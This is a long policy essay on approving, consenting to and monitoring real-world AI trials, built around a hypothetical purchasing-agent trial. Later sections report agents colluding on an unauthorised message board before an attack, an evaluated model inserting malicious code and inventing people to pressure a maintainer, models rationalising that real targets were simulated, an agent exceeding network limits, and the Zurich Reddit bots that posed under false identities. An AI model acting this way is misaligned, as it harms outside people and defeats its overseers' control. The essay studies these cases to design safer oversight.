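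Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions for providers*, and its *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives the same date for the new testing provisions. But the EU postponed the main duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

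Because the dates differ, a company can sell CV-ranking software for 16 months without meeting the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, while Article 60 appears to require approval to test it before sale. A company might argue that Article 60 has no effect yet, because the article that defines high-risk systems has been postponed. On either reading, the company has a reason to launch the product and skip the test.

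Article 60 also requires the Commission to specify what a test plan must contain. The Commission adopted detailed rules for regulatory sandboxes in an implementing regulation of 10 November 2026 (Europalov, *KI-forordningen*, 2026), but these do not cover tests outside sandboxes. The EU's data protection supervisor noted in comments on the draft that the regulation is based on Article 58, which concerns sandboxes (EDPS, 2026). It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted separate rules on test plans. Without them, a developer has only the Act's short definition of a plan, and authorities in different countries may ask for different things.

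Inside a regulatory sandbox, the authority both advises and supervises the developer. The 2026 amendments merge the test plan into the wider sandbox plan. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines. This protection should make developers more willing to admit problems, but officials who helped design a test may be reluctant to stop it.

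### California's permits for driverless cars

California has more experience than almost any other authority in approving AI trials among members of the public. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them.

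In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

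Cruise and the DMV disagreed about whether Cruise had shown officials the part of the video in which its car dragged a pedestrian. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV could have taken the cars off the road in a day, but it did so 22 days after the accident, partly because it relied on Cruise for the facts. The approver of an AI trial should have its own access to the logs, so that it doesn't have to wait for the operator to describe an incident.

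California still uses the three kinds of permit. In 2025 the DMV proposed minimum test mileages for each stage. Since July 2026, state law has allowed police to issue a notice to a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

This system would be hard to copy for every AI agent. Only a few dozen companies have asked to test cars in California, whereas anyone with a laptop can run an agent. Permits make more sense for trials in the full-review tier, especially if the agent can spend large sums or enter other people's computer systems.

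### Private money and friendlier places

The research councils could stop SPICE's balloon by withholding money, but nobody has that power over a company with its own investors. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up developing particles to reflect sunlight, had raised about $75 million by late 2025. In 2024 Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate official, wrote governance recommendations for Stardust, which Jinnah and Dove list among the year's developments. Hiring an adviser is better than consulting nobody, but a company can still reject the advice.

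Stardust would still need a place for its aircraft to take off. Smith (2025), in *Field Experiments*, a presentation on geoengineering in the upper atmosphere, argues that serious experiments will require a state sponsor because governments regulate flying so heavily. An AI firm needs only servers and email accounts to run a trial. Privately funded trials therefore face fewer obstacles in AI than in geoengineering, and a voluntary scheme is likely to miss the firms that most need review.

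A firm can also move its trial to a place with looser rules. In December 2016 Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's permit, and California revoked the cars' registrations. Uber took them to Arizona, where the governor had publicly welcomed the company and the state required much less of it before testing. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the US government, blamed mainly the inattentive safety driver, but listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The accident might have happened in California too.

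Geoengineering companies and researchers have the same option. After the start-up Make Sunsets released material in Mexico, the Mexican government said in January 2023 that it would prohibit large-scale solar geoengineering, partly because nobody had consulted the country. The company continued its launches in the United States, where federal law requires people who modify the weather to report it but not to get approval. Smith imagines Chile and New Zealand jointly hosting a small experiment. He doubts that the great powers would forbid it and thinks they would be more likely to demand transparency and a role in it.

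Smith's argument depends on the experiment being too small to have physical effects anywhere. Other countries could complain that it offended their beliefs, but not that it had harmed them. The argument doesn't carry over to the hypothetical purchasing trial, because suppliers elsewhere would lose the same amount of time even if the firm ran its agents from a country with no rules.

AI rules should therefore apply according to where the affected people are, regardless of where the operator keeps its servers. Article 60 requires the plan to be submitted to the authority in the country where the test takes place. That country is easy to identify for a test in a hospital, but not for a test of agents that write to suppliers across Europe. Article 60a gives developers another reason to look for a more permissive country, because some member states may refuse to allow tests and others may compete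 to attract them. If the operator had to list the countries of its intended recipients, an overseer would at least know which other authorities to notify.

### The cost of delay

Opponents of prior approval can cite a case from American hospitals. By 2007, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan were using a short checklist to prevent infections from catheters, and infection rates had fallen by up to two-thirds. The hospitals didn't need an ethics board's permission to use the checklist, but researchers were also recording the results to find out whether it worked. The federal office that enforces the Common Rule decided that this was research without proper review, and data collection stopped until the office relented early in 2008.

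Reviewers have a reason to err on the side of delay. People will blame them if they approve a trial that hurts someone, but if they delay a trial that would have revealed a dangerous fault, those harmed by the fault will probably never learn of the delay. The problem is worse for AI because developers replace their models within months. A six-month review might approve a version that nobody uses any more, after its successor has gone on sale without an open trial. Smith argues similarly that governments and vulnerable communities want to know whether geoengineering works, and that it is hard to justify keeping them ignorant.

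SCoPEx gives this objection some support. The committee existed for almost five years, and the experiment never released any particles.

Avoiding scrutiny doesn't reliably save time. In April 2024 a team led from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. Jinnah and Dove report that city staff had given permission, but that the team had kept the experiment quiet to limit controversy. Residents and campaign groups complained, and the city council stopped the experiment. An opponent of review might argue that public attention would have ended it anyway, and a single case can't settle that.

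An overseer can limit delay without abandoning review. The Michigan project needed a quick decision from somebody who could see that recording infections put no patient at extra risk. Overseers can set a short deadline for low-risk AI trials and treat them as approved if it passes without a decision. A trial in the full-review tier should still need explicit approval, but if the deadline passes, the firm should be able to take its application to a more senior official who must decide. The reviewers should also publish how long they take and how often they refuse, so that others can see the downsides of their caution.

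The objection about delay is also weaker when the benefits go mainly to the experimenter. If the invented firm waits a month, it learns a month later how suppliers respond to its agents, and the suppliers lose nothing.

### Who would approve the invented trial

In the European Union, probably nobody outside the firm would have to approve the trial. Article 60 doesn't cover an ordinary purchasing agent that is already on sale. A regulatory sandbox probably wouldn't be available either, because according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the new rules, applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially. The firm might have to assess the trial's effects on personal data, but would have to consult the data protection authority beforehand only if it found a high risk it couldn't reduce.

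If the same company developed both the agent and the underlying model, the EU's AI Office would generally supervise the agent's compliance with the AI Act. The office can demand records, inspect premises and impose fines for breaches. A national authority would normally supervise an agent built on another company's model. Neither would have to approve the trial before it started.

The answer is much the same in the United States. A private firm using its own money is outside the Common Rule, and no federal agency licenses trials of purchasing agents. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, but generally only afterwards. The main federal law on commercial email covers messages that advertise something, so it might not apply to a request to buy printer paper. If a university ran the trial with federal money, it would have to consult its ethics board, which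 could decide that the suppliers were not human subjects.

The invented firm would therefore approve its own trial in both places unless it chose otherwise. An independent committee with a binding contract is its best available option, because the members could understand the system, decide within weeks and stop the messages. The committee's approval should specify the version of the agent, its permissions and the agreed list of recipients. It should allow 1,070 messages, expire on a fixed date, and lapse if the firm changes the model or its safeguards.

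| Approver | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power to stop a trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | None | Knows the system well, and outsiders' interests less well | Hours or days | Immediate, if it is willing |
| Research ethics board | Moderate, since most members usually work for the same institution | Strong on harm to participants, often limited on AI | Often weeks | Can suspend research it oversees |
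| Panel like Stanford's | Moderate, for the same reason | Broad, including effects on society | Fits into a grant round | Can hold back money before the start |
| Independent committee | Good, if the firm can't dismiss members or vary their pay | Depends on who joins | Weeks if the rules exist, possibly years if they don't | Usually advisory, unless a contract gives it control |
| EU authority under Article 60 | Good | Likely to vary between countries | 30 days, after which silence usually counts as approval | Can suspend or end a test, but only of high-risk systems not yet on sale |
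| California's DMV | Good | Specialised in vehicles | Slower, with a new permit for each stage | Can suspend permits at once, if it learns the facts |

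## Consent, notice and a say for the people affected

An independent committee could approve the invented firm's 1,070 messages without consulting any of the suppliers. Medical researchers would normally ask each participant for consent first, and the EU takes the same approach to tests of high-risk AI. Asking everyone works when a test has a short list of participants, but an agent on the open web can affect people whom no one has identified as participants.

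### Asking each person

Under Article 61 of the EU's AI Act, a developer who tests a high-risk system in the real world must first get each participant's freely given consent. The developer must explain the test's purpose and conditions, how long the person will take part, what inconvenience to expect, how to get the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact. It must also date and record the consent and give the person a copy.

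People can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. Under Article 60 they can also demand that the developer delete their personal data. A company testing CV-ranking software on 40 job applicants could meet these requirements. It could ask all 40 for consent and have a recruiter read the applications of those who refused.

Under an exception in Article 60, the police may run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test and its outcome have no negative effect on the people involved and that the police delete those people's data afterwards. For example, detectives testing software that profiles suspects in a fraud case couldn't realistically ask the suspects first, so they would have to keep the software's output out of the real investigation, perhaps by testing it on a closed case. Article 60 doesn't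 require them to tell the suspects afterwards.

The Act gives these rights to "subjects", meaning natural persons who participate in the test. Someone who opens an unexpected email from an AI agent isn't clearly a participant, and can't withdraw from an email they have already read.

The invented firm can at least find out whom it will write to. Ava Callegari of WebProNews argues that testers should allow outside access only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations, according to a summary by Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. With a checked list, the firm could ask every supplier on it for consent, but it could not ask the suppliers' other customers.

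Asking for consent could also take up more of people's time than the trial. If one business in ten agreed to take part, the firm would have to ask 10,700 businesses to recruit 1,070. At a minute each, those businesses would spend 178 hours on the requests, over three times the 54 hours that the trial would take. When the harm is a few lost minutes, individual consent is not worthwhile even for the people it protects. The businesses that agreed would probably also be friendlier to AI than the rest.

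### Facebook and r/changemyview

Researchers also skip consent when they think asking would spoil the result. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general terms as consent. Many users were angry, and the journal later published an expression of concern about the lack of a proper chance to opt out.

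A team at the University of Zurich went further and secretly deployed AI bots on r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum forbids undisclosed AI. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team tried to run 34 accounts, but 21 had their posts hidden from other users within two weeks, and the other 13 continued.

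In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe the method. For each post, AI models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model picked the best, and an account published it after a random delay. Some replies were generic, while others were personalised using the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from old posts. A third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the prompt for guessing posters' traits stated that the users had given informed consent, although they had not.

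Counts of the comments differ. The Decoder gives 1,783, the moderators said about 1,700, and the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied contains 1,532. The team estimated that its accounts wrote 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts, or about 0.2 per cent.

The team said it had read every comment before posting to make sure none was harmful. Even so, accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the comments claimed some social, professional or personal identity, so the practice was common. The team was looking for harmful arguments and apparently did not count a false identity as harm. An overseer should therefore require a person to read an agent's messages and also specify what the agent may not claim.

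The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules (Retraction Watch, *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025). This advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators add in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the team later switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

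The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. They filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but replied that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. On 26 April the moderators told the forum, and Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the team decided within days not to publish and later apologised. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

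In the unpublished draft, the personalised replies changed the poster's mind most often, 18 per cent of the time. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) notes that outside scientists will probably never be able to check that figure fully. The experiment therefore damaged a community's trust without producing a result that others can rely on.

### Whether consent would have spoiled the study

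The Zurich team argued that volunteers know somebody may try to persuade them, whereas the targets of a real manipulator don't. This is a serious argument, but researchers can conceal part of a study from people who have agreed to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants gave informed consent, but nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a similar study whose organisers revealed the persuader's identity at the end. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers warned participants that some information might be inaccurate and later corrected the false claims.

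These studies can show whether an AI persuades better than a human, but they can't fully show how people respond when they aren't expecting an experiment. Researchers could get closer to this by asking forum members to agree that they may meet an undisclosed AI in the next six months. Most people would stop thinking about it after a week or two. The volunteers would still differ from other members, but the study would deceive only people who had agreed to it.

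When even this won't work, an ethics committee may consider waiving prior consent. The bioethicist Samia Hurst lists her conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The study should carry no more risk than daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be valuable enough to justify the waiver. The researchers must also tell people as soon as possible and let them remove their data. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist would probably have failed the risk condition, though she admits she might not have foreseen it.

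She would also have required the moderators' permission. Researchers who want to work in a school ask the school first, and she thinks moderators protect their forum in much the same way.

### Permission from a community

The case for asking a community is strongest when a trial can't leave out the people who refuse. The invented firm can delete a supplier who refuses from its list, but a scientist releasing mosquitoes can't exempt one house, because the insects will fly in from next door. A forum is similar, since members who never receive an AI reply may still stop trusting that the others are human. In these cases, one person's refusal would either stop the trial or have no effect, so researchers look for someone who can speak for everyone.

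| Trial | Whom the organisers asked | When | Whether a refusal counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, 2024–25 | A university committee, but no users or moderators | Before the start | No, the team disregarded advice to follow the forum's rules |
| SCoPEx equipment flight, Sweden | The Swedish Space Corporation, but not the Saami Council | Before announcing the plan in December 2020 | Yes in practice, though the Saami Council had no formal veto |
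| Cloud-brightening test, Alameda, 2024 | City staff, but not the elected council or residents | Before spraying began | Yes, the council stopped the test once it found out |
| Balloon flights, United Kingdom, 2022 | Nobody | Never | Nobody had the chance to refuse |
| Modified mosquitoes, Florida Keys | Voters | 2016, over four years before the release | Partly, the organisers moved the site |
| Modified mosquitoes, Bana, Burkina Faso | The village | For several years before the 2019 release | The project promised that it would, but the village agreed |

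Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* reports that the Saami Council objected to the lack of consultation and to a technology that does nothing about the emissions that cause climate change. Swedish environmental groups feared a slippery slope. The Swedish Space Corporation, the team's local partner, called off the flight.

David Keith told Undark that his team had been too open, because talking to journalists early had led to heavy coverage that helped end the experiment. His account is compatible with the Saami Council's, since a team can talk to the press at length and still say very little to the people living near the launch site.

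Keith suspects that the Alameda team became secretive in reaction to his experience. The team, which hoped eventually to make clouds reflect more sunlight, said that it was spraying very small amounts of sea salt and that every expert it had consulted considered the spray safe. The city's own consultants also found no measurable health risk, but notice of the test had come late, and the council voted unanimously against it. One speaker at the meeting accused the team of going "to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny".

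By contrast, the British balloon flights, which carried a small amount of sulphate, went ahead without notice or government approval, according to the environmental news site Mongabay. A cynical researcher could conclude that the safest way to finish an experiment is to tell nobody. Approvers can remove that incentive by refusing to consider any trial unless its organisers show whom they have told.

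Asking a community also requires deciding who belongs to it, and that decision can change the answer. In the Florida Keys, the company Oxitec planned to release mosquitoes in the suburb of Key Haven. In non-binding votes, about 65 per cent of Key Haven voters opposed the release, but about 58 per cent of voters across the county favoured it. The local mosquito-control board left Key Haven out, and in 2021 Oxitec released its mosquitoes elsewhere in the county without another vote.

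The research project Target Malaria sought collective agreement from the village of Bana, and individual consent only from people with a direct role, such as householders who let researchers collect mosquitoes indoors. The male mosquitoes it released were sterile and carried no gene drive. Burkina Faso's government still suspended the project's work in the country in August 2025, so a village's agreement doesn't guarantee national approval.

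A gene drive would make the problem worse, because the insects could reach villages that never agreed. The National Academies' 2016 report distinguished between communities near a release site, stakeholders with a personal or professional interest, and the wider public. An AI agent that posts on public websites has no release site, so the users of each website may be the closest equivalent to a local community.

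### Substitutes for asking

An operator who can't ask people individually can publish a notice, which costs little and gives organised groups time to object. The residents of Alameda would have wanted that time. Andrea Hinwood, chief scientist of the UN Environment Programme, told Mongabay she would like a register of geoengineering experiments and their outcomes. But few paper suppliers will check a register of AI trials, so a notice is mostly useful to journalists, regulators and trade associations.

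Labelling reaches everyone who gets a message. Article 50 of the AI Act generally requires developers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. On Reddit, a label would have made the false life stories pointless. It would have helped less with other dubious claims, and Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules alone can't solve the problem. Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research, which readers would still have had to check. People also see a label only when they get the message, so it can help them decide how to respond but not whether to be contacted.

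An opt-out list lets people refuse further contact, as long as it covers every copy of the agent and the firm's later trials. A list shared between firms would be better, because ten firms with separate lists could each send the same person a first message. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission advised against a national do-not-email list, partly because spammers could use it as a source of working addresses. A shared list for AI trials could avoid this if firms submitted the addresses they planned to use and the list's operator told them which to remove.

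The platform that hosts a trial can also refuse or set conditions. The r/changemyview moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and pointed to studies in which the forum had taken part (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). But a platform's interests may differ from its users'. Facebook ran the experiment on its own platform, so its permission gave users no protection. On Reddit, an overseer should require agreement from both the company and the moderators. Email has no equivalent host to speak for recipients.

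When nobody can list the people affected, such as the suppliers' other customers, the best substitute is probably a panel of people in a similar position. Panel members can point out that a trial falls in the busiest week of the year or that a message sounds like a firm order. They can't consent for anyone else, though. An operator could also choose friendly members, so the approver should pick them, and should have to answer their objections in writing.

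None of this is enough when the effects could be severe. If an agent might send a patient's medical file to a stranger, a public notice and a label won't protect the patient, so the operator has to remove the agent's access to the file or get the patient's consent.

### Whether a few people should have a veto

Some scientists think the right to refuse gives a few people too much power. Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist, has argued that avoiding research on solar geoengineering is riskier than doing the research. Peter Irvine of University College London told Undark that even if solar geoengineering is a bad idea, people should learn more about it to be sure. The people who might gain most from that knowledge, such as farmers facing extreme heat, had no vote in Sweden or Alameda.

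The argument has a strong counterpart in AI. The r/changemyview moderators said they would have refused the Zurich experiment, and other forums might do the same, but criminals who run secret bots won't ask permission. If every forum refuses, the public may find out how well covert persuasion works only when people abuse it.

The objectors may not always be few, however. A 2021 Pew survey found that 75 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned about using solar geoengineering, although only a minority were familiar with it. More than 530 people from 67 countries have signed an open letter urging governments not to use it, and about 2,000 organisations have endorsed its call. Researchers who claim to act for a silent majority may be wrong about what most people want.

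Covert trials can also make other research harder. Researchers told The Atlantic they feared that the uproar over the Zurich experiment would undermine colleagues who study AI's influence by conventional methods. If forum members suspect every researcher, fewer of them will volunteer for honest studies.

A fair rule would separate objections to taking part from objections to the research. Anyone who doesn't want an agent's messages should be able to refuse them, and a forum should be able to bar the agent from its pages, but neither should be able to forbid a trial among people who accept it. The Saami Council's complaint about consultation would then carry great weight near the launch site, while its complaint about climate policy would be one argument for the approver to consider. This wouldn't satisfy opponents who think small experiments lead to large ones, because a refusal in Sweden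 would only move the balloon somewhere else.

If no place is willing to take part and the question is important enough, an independent body could still waive consent on conditions like Hurst's. The Zurich team in effect granted itself that waiver, against its own committee's advice.

### Notice and refusal in the invented trial

For the purchasing agent, the committee can combine several substitutes. The firm could take its 1,070 addresses from a supplier directory, with the directory's agreement. Two weeks before the trial, the directory could put a short notice with an opt-out link in a newsletter its members already get. This would take suppliers far less time than 10,700 separate requests. A small panel of sales staff and ordinary buyers could review the messages before the committee approves them.

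Each message should begin with a notice that names the firm and explains that an AI wrote the message and that the firm is studying the replies. The message should also give a telephone number that a person answers and a link that stops all contact from the firm's agents. The firm can still learn how suppliers respond to an unexpected agent, because most of them won't have read the notice.

If the message also had to say that no purchase could follow, many suppliers would sensibly ignore it, and the firm would learn little from the reply rate. It can avoid this by giving the agents a real shopping list and having an employee place the orders. Suppliers would then have a chance of a sale in return for their three minutes.

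The firm might also want to know how suppliers treat a message they think a person wrote. It could pay some suppliers to accept a few unlabelled enquiries at unannounced times over six months, and afterwards tell each supplier which enquiries an agent had sent. It shouldn't remove the label from messages to suppliers who haven't agreed to this.

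## Scaling up in stages, monitoring and stopping

The invented firm would learn from the 1,070 labelled messages how suppliers respond to an unexpected agent. It would learn much less about rare faults, or about what happens when 200 copies compete for the same stock. If the firm still wants to run all 200 copies and asks the committee for permission to scale up gradually, the committee has to decide how large each stage can be, how to monitor the agents, and when to stop them.

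### A staged plan for the invented trial

The firm proposes three stages, in which each copy sends 50 messages a day. A stage can begin only if the previous stage caused no serious event, such as an agent disclosing private information or leading a supplier to turn away another customer.

| Stage | Copies | Days | Messages | Clean messages so far | Serious events still possible in this stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
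| 1 | 2 | 3 | 300 | 0 | Unknown |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 7,000 | 300 | Up to about 70 |
| 3 | 200 | 20 | 200,000 | 7,300 | Up to about 82 |

The last column comes from the rule of three. If n independent messages cause no serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. To see why, let p be the chance that one message causes a serious event. The chance that n messages cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

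If 300 messages produce no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, which would mean an average of 70 serious events in stage two. If stage two also produces none, the highest likely rate falls to about 1 in 2,400. But stage three is so much larger that even this lower rate would mean more serious events, about 82 on average.

These are upper limits. The real rate may be zero, and the firm could fairly complain that the committee is worrying about events nobody has seen. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the firm would have a 48 per cent chance of getting through both early stages without a serious event, and would cause about 20 such events in stage three.

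The committee can also start from the number of serious events it is willing to risk. If it wants the upper limit to be three in any stage, no stage can be larger than the total number of clean messages before it. The total could then double with each stage, so starting from 300, the firm would need ten more stages to pass 200,000. With two weeks between stages, the waiting alone would take nearly five months.

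Even this would not prove that the trial was safe. To bring the upper limit for stage three below one event, the firm would need more than 600,000 clean messages, three times as many as in stage three. A clean record is therefore weak evidence against rare, severe harm, so the committee has to rely mainly on removing the permissions that make such harm possible, and use the stages to catch more common faults.

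The rule of three also assumes that somebody notices every serious event. If the firm's monitoring would catch only half of them, the true rate could still be about 1 in 50 after 300 messages with no detected events, which would mean about 140 events in stage two.

Some harms also take time to appear. A supplier who set stock aside for an agent may not discover the mistake until the end of the month. The firm's stages of 3, 7 and 20 days fill its 30-day trial, leaving no time to wait for complaints or read the logs. The committee should require a gap after each stage, much as biologists studying gene drives need to see several generations before they enlarge a release.

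### Why copies of one model are not independent

The 200 copies share a model, instructions and software, so a situation that confuses one will probably confuse the others. If stage one happens not to include that situation, none of the 300 messages will reveal the problem.

Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of messages in each group and r measures how similar they are. Stage one has six groups of 50 messages, one for each copy on each day. If r were 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 300 messages would be worth about 51 independent ones. By the rule of three, over 400 serious events would then be possible in stage two, instead of 70. The correction is only approximate for events this rare.

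Copies can also influence one another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August on its investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. Purchasing agents may behave differently, but the case shows that an operator can't assume its agents are independent just because it intended to keep them apart.

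Agents can affect each other even when they don't run at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that in its July evaluation, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind, so an overseer would have been wrong to count those runs as independent evidence.

Some faults can't occur in a small stage. Two copies form only one pair that could interfere with each other, while 20 copies form 190 pairs and 200 form 19,900. Under its plan, the firm doesn't test 200 copies together until it is ready to send 200,000 messages.

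The committee could instead have all 200 copies send five messages a day for seven days. That also makes 7,000 messages, but it would show whether the agents crowd the same suppliers before the firm sends many more. The firm should first try this in its replica of the supplier listings.

### The AI Security Institute's July evaluation

The same AISI evaluation shows that an experienced operator can find a problem late, even if it then stops the trial quickly. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where agents attempt security challenges such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, in virtual machines separated from its other systems. Staff had turned off the developers' filters. They had also allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a capable human attacker would.

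Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI reports the totals for the two models responsible, and the remaining figures are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
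| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. The other five models didn't overstep in any of their 44 runs, but by the rule of three their rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, even if the runs were independent and the models equally risky. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not all separate incidents.

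That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The trial's safety therefore depended partly on outsiders who had never agreed to that role.

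On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. At the full rate of the invented trial, the agents would send about 420 messages in an hour and 30,000 in three days, so detecting a problem sooner would help far more than stopping the agents faster once it was detected.

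AISI names several causes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and their instructions didn't prohibit deception or using the internet against real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within its limits, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. The evaluation also had no dedicated live monitoring, which could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

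Similar impossible tasks could arise in the purchasing trial. If the firm tells an agent to find paper at a price nobody offers, the agent may pressure suppliers or invent other buyers. Staff should check that each shopping list is achievable and let the agent report that it failed.

AISI cautions that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also couldn't be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

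The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It resumed most evaluation work at the end of September, after completing a first phase of changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had introduced live monitoring, reassessed how it designs evaluations and tightened internet access, which staff must now justify for a test instead of granting by default.

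### What the replays add

The institute also investigated whether a clearer warning would have prevented the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

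In these experiments, researchers gave the model a summary of its earlier actions, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express.

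Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Because these replays started from that point, the 83 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often a new run would go wrong. In the original evaluation, only 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included any unsanctioned action.

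Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true, but those systems weren't monitoring AISI's test. An overseer can count a safeguard only if it will be running during the trial.

The replays are a good reason not to treat instructions as a safety control. The invented firm should tell its agents that the suppliers are real, but it still needs a mail server that rejects addresses outside the approved list. It also shouldn't rely on asking an agent whether a message is harmless. Monitors who read only an agent's reasoning could accept a bad justification, so they also need to see what the agent does.

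Results for one model may not apply to its successor either. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If the invented firm updates its model after stage one, the 300 clean messages are evidence about the old version, and the count should restart from zero.

### When an automatic stop fails

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run went beyond its permitted network access. Monitoring raised an alert quickly, but the automatic stop failed, and staff had to end the run by hand hours later. AISI, by contrast, had been slow to notice its incident but quick to stop it.

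If the invented firm took two and a half hours to stop its agents, they would send about 1,040 more messages at the full rate, almost as many as in the entire smaller trial the committee considered earlier. A person on call is therefore a poor substitute for a working automatic stop. Participants in a US government workshop on AI incidents also warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

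A safer design stops the agents when a control breaks. For example, each copy's permission to send email could expire every 15 minutes unless the monitoring system renewed it. If the monitoring failed, the copies would send at most about 104 more messages between them. The firm could also hold every message for an hour before sending it, since few purchasing enquiries are that urgent. Staff who spotted a fault within the hour could then delete the faulty messages before any supplier saw them.

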